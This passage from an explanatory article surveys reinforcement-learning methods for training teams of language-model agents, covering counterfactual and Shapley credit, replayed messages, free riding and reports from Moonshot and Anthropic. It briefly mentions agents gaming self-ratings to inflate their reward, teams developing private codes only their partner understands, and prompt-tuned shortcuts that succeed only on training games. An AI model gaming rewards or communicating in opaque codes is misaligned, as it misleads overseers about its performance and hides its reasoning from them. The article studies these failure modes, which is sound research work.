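Counterfactual credit beat the shared reward with all four models, but only by 5 to 11 problems out of 500. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems, it beat the shared reward by 10 to 15 points with three of the models but trailed it by 12.5 with Qwen2.5-7B. With a different training algorithm, an OLMo model scored 84.4 percent on MATH500 using counterfactual credit and 87.0 percent using the shared reward. Counterfactual credit also needed extra computation for the solo answers.

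Luck in the solo answers may be one reason the gains are small. In the table of four attempts, the solver's luck was the same with and without the plan, but in practice the solo answer is a separate attempt. If a solver ignores the plan and is right half the time, its solo result will differ from the team's result half the time, and the planner will then get a credit of +1 or −1 even though its plan had no effect. The variance of this credit is 0.5, twice that of a reward measured against the group's average. Averaging several solo answers would reduce the variance. Li and colleagues prove that their method doesn't bias training and that it reduces noise when the solo result is a better baseline than zero, but GRPO's group average is already a better baseline than zero.

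They also tested a method that uses fewer resources, in which the two agents rate themselves and each other. The ratings change a reward of +1 or −1 by at most 0.2 in either direction, so the reward still depends mainly on whether the answer is correct. On MATH500, this method matched the shared reward with OLMo and beat it by 1.4 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B. An agent could in principle learn to rate itself highly whenever it expects the answer to be right.

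### Shapley values

Assigning credit by removing agents one at a time gives odd results when their contributions overlap. If two solvers each always find the right answer, removing either one doesn't change the team's result, so both get zero credit.

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, avoids this by crediting each agent with what it adds when it joins the team, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one by one. Each of the two solvers adds 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, so each gets 0.5.

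Suppose that a planner answering alone succeeds 20 percent of the time, a solver alone 50 percent, and the two together 80 percent.

| Order | Planner adds | Solver adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planner first | 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Solver first | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The two values add up to the team's 0.8. Removing one agent at a time would instead give 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 0.9, more credit than the team earned.

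*SHARP*, another method from 2026, trains agent teams with Shapley values. Calculating these exactly requires a result for every possible subset of the team, or 4 subsets for two agents and 1,024 for ten. Some subsets also make little sense, such as a team with no agent to write the answer.

### Replaying a single message

Removal and Shapley values both measure how much an agent's presence contributes, but a planner already on the team needs to learn which of its plans are better. Chen and colleagues' method, C3, compares plans by going back to the point where the planner wrote its message, substituting another plan and letting the rest of the team finish the task again.

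In their two-agent training, the planner writes two plans for each problem and the solver attempts each plan four times. Suppose plan A leads to three right answers and plan B to one, for average rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. Each plan's advantage is its average minus that of the alternatives:

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - b_{-j}$$

where $\hat{Q}_j$ is the average reward after message $j$ and $b_{-j}$ is the average after the other messages. Plan A gets +0.5 and plan B gets −0.5. The solver's four answers to plan A are compared in the same way. A right answer gets 1 − 2/3 = +1/3, because two of the other three were right, and the wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1. If the solver ignores the plans, both plans have about the same average and neither gets much credit.

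The measurement is unbiased but still noisy. With $n$ alternatives and $B$ reruns in total, the variance of each advantage due to chance in the reruns is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward after a given message. For two plans, eight reruns and a solver that is right about half the time, this is 0.125, a standard deviation of about 0.35. The gap of 0.5 between the plans could therefore easily be luck, and training has to average over many problems.

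To check the credit assigned to plans, Chen and colleagues ranked several plans for the same problem using four reruns of each. This ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with one based on 16 fresh reruns, slightly below the 0.73 correlation between two rankings based on 16 reruns. A separate model trained to predict each plan's value from the same data reached only 0.29.

They then trained two-agent teams from Qwen3-4B with three methods, each using eight runs per problem. MAPPO, an older method, uses a learned prediction of future reward as its baseline. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs, with generated text limited to 512 tokens.

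| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 3.3% | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 5.3% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 8.0% | 96.3% | 93.4% |

C3's lead on MATH500 is large and held up over five runs, but some of it may come from learning to fit solutions into 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and only one training run per method, C3 raised the average on four benchmarks by 2.3 points over the untrained team, compared with 1.2 for MAPPO. C3 also used 37 percent fewer training tokens than MAPPO in that test because it reuses each plan. Producing eight answers takes ten messages when two plans get four answers each, compared with sixteen when each answer has its own plan.

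### Longer chains and missing records

C3 has trouble with longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the reruns for the first agent's message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The first message in the ten-agent chain made little difference to the final answer, so the alternatives were hard to rank, even though the measurement wasn't much noisier than in shorter chains. Longer chains also spread a fixed number of reruns over more messages. Eight reruns across five agents leave fewer than two each, too few to compare alternatives.

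The method also needs a record of everything that affects the later agents, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next. A rerun can't restore a website that has changed since the first run.

Zhang's survey of credit assignment proves that without reruns, a text log may not even show whether a message helped or hurt. For example, a planner might add a warning to half its plans, depending on a tool result that nobody logged, while its team succeeds at every task. The log would be the same whether the warnings prevented failures in those tasks and would have been harmless in the others, or made no difference in those tasks and would have caused the others to fail.

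There is still little research on these questions. Zhang counted 56 methods for assigning credit up to July 2026, only four of which were designed for several agents.

### Roles and weights

Some training methods give models different roles. ReMA trains one model to decide how to approach a problem and another to carry out the reasoning. MALT trains one model to write an answer, one to check it and one to refine it. According to Chen and colleagues, MALT labels each role's output using a tree of sampled continuations, similarly to C3, but then trains on the stored labels instead of fresh runs. In MAPoRL, several models answer the same question, discuss it and revise their answers, and training rewards the discussion as well as the result.

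The roles can share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts, or each role can have its own weights. Sharing saves memory, since three separate 7-billion-weight models have 21 billion weights in total. What the model learns in one role may also help it in another, but every update to the planner also changes the solver. Separate weights let the roles specialise and use models of different sizes.

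Li and colleagues tested one such mixed team, which paired a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 73.6 percent to about 87 percent with each of their three rewards. This matched the best result from a team with OLMo in both roles, although the mixed team had started nine points lower. The experiment changed the models as well as separating the weights, so it doesn't show whether separating the weights helps by itself.

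### Would one model do as well?

Two agents write more text than one, and more text often helps even with a single agent. With a limit of 512 tokens per reply, for example, a two-agent team can use 1,024. A fair test would therefore give a single model as many tokens as the team in training and in use, perhaps by letting it answer twice or revise its answer.

None of the comparisons above matches computation between a team and a single model. Chen and colleagues gave each method the same number of runs per problem, but every method trained a two-agent team. Li and colleagues state that their comparisons don't match computation. They also report that in some pairings on MATH500, the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker's help. Adding an agent can therefore hurt performance, even though the team uses more computation. Whether a well-trained team would beat a single model using the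 same amount of computation remains open.

### Idle agents and free riders

An agent can be idle because it contributes nothing or because the other agents ignore its messages. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring how much the next agent's reply changes when the message changes. If the reply barely changes, the message does not contribute to the reward.

Free riding means deliberately leaving the work to others. The economist Bengt Holmström explained in 1982 why it happens in teams: a worker pays the full cost of an effort but receives only a share of what it brings in. Malenfant built this into the game in which one agent can pay to uncover a danger to another. When two agents play, helping adds 1 point to the team's total. The helper receives a share $\alpha$ of that point, pays a fee $k$ and gives up a safe reward of 0.35, so a selfish agent helps only if

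$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

If the fee is 0.1, an agent that receives 40 percent of the benefit should refuse to help, even though helping would cost 0.45 and bring the team a benefit of 1.

Training on a team reward can remove one cause of free riding, because every agent can be credited with the whole reward instead of a share of it. Idleness can still be stable, though. Once a solver has learned to do everything itself, the planner's output no longer affects the result, so training gives the planner no signal to improve. Qu and colleagues found a similar equilibrium in which one agent did most of the work. Counterfactual credit stops rewarding the idle planner for the solver's success, but giving it zero credit doesn't teach it to help.

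Malenfant also changed models' weights, though not with a shared team reward. In one test, models learned to imitate scripted games in which agents paid for the information, passed it on and acted on it. After this training, every agent made the right final choice in 64.7 percent of games with SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, up from 0.9 percent. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B learned to pay for the information in 74.5 percent of cases but passed it on in only 6 percent, and its teams almost never succeeded. Counting only how often agents paid for the information would have missed this failure.

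### Codes and shortcuts that only work in training

A team can develop a private code even when credit is assigned accurately. C3 scores a message by how the current partner responds to it, so a plan written in a code that only this solver understands would earn full credit, as would other habits that suit only one partner. Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates found a convention of this kind when they fell silent so that only the imposter talked. Pairing a planner from one training run with a solver from another would reveal such codes, as pairing agents from different runs did in Hanabi, and freezing one partner during training might prevent them.

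A team can also learn a shortcut that makes communication unnecessary. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the prompts for Muse Spark 1.1 without changing its weights. Team success rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while the share of cases in which agents paid for information fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. In the games used to improve the prompts, the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one, and the new prompts instructed agents to avoid it. Success fell to 12.5 percent when that option was no longer always dangerous, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was the dangerous one. The original prompt did well in both cases.

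### What the laboratories report

The Chinese company Moonshot has given the clearest public account of training a large team of agents. According to Moonshot's own figures, reported by Zhang (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, its Kimi K2.5 model can direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, and K2.6 can direct up to 300 over 4,000 steps.

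Moonshot trains only the orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, and keeps the sub-agents frozen. This avoids much of the problem of assigning credit among agents, because only one agent is learning and the others are part of its environment. The orchestrator tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot added a temporary reward for working in parallel. Because this could encourage it to create pointless sub-agents, Moonshot also rewarded completed subtasks. However, the sub-agents never learn to work better with the orchestrator or with each other.

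An orchestrator has to decide when to create a sub-agent, which agent to give a task, how the agents should communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. In a collection of 84 papers and systems up to May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trained the decision of when to stop. Public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code shows that both can run several agents in parallel, but not whether the companies train the agents to coordinate.

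*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026), published by Anthropic, describes how 1,000 agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof. One agent led and 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes.

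Dozens of agents and a researcher had taken 11 days to produce the earlier proof, using about three times as many output tokens. The new team had a different model as well as the 47 lemmas, so the saving can't be credited to teamwork alone. The team's structure came from its instructions and tools, so the result is best treated as a baseline for what models can do without training as a particular team. Anthropic may well train for coordination too. In its job listing *Research Engineer, Agents*, the company says it wants Claude to coordinate with groups of other agents and names fine-tuning as one possible means, alongside better tools and infrastructure.

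Agents work together less well without a clear hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that they cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined request and response, but struggle as independent peers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested existing models from three companies with simulated users who shared resources such as a budget or a group food order. The models did worse in all four environments when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and some teams stalled as they grew. Naming a leader and stating clear priorities helped with the shared budget, and preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food order.
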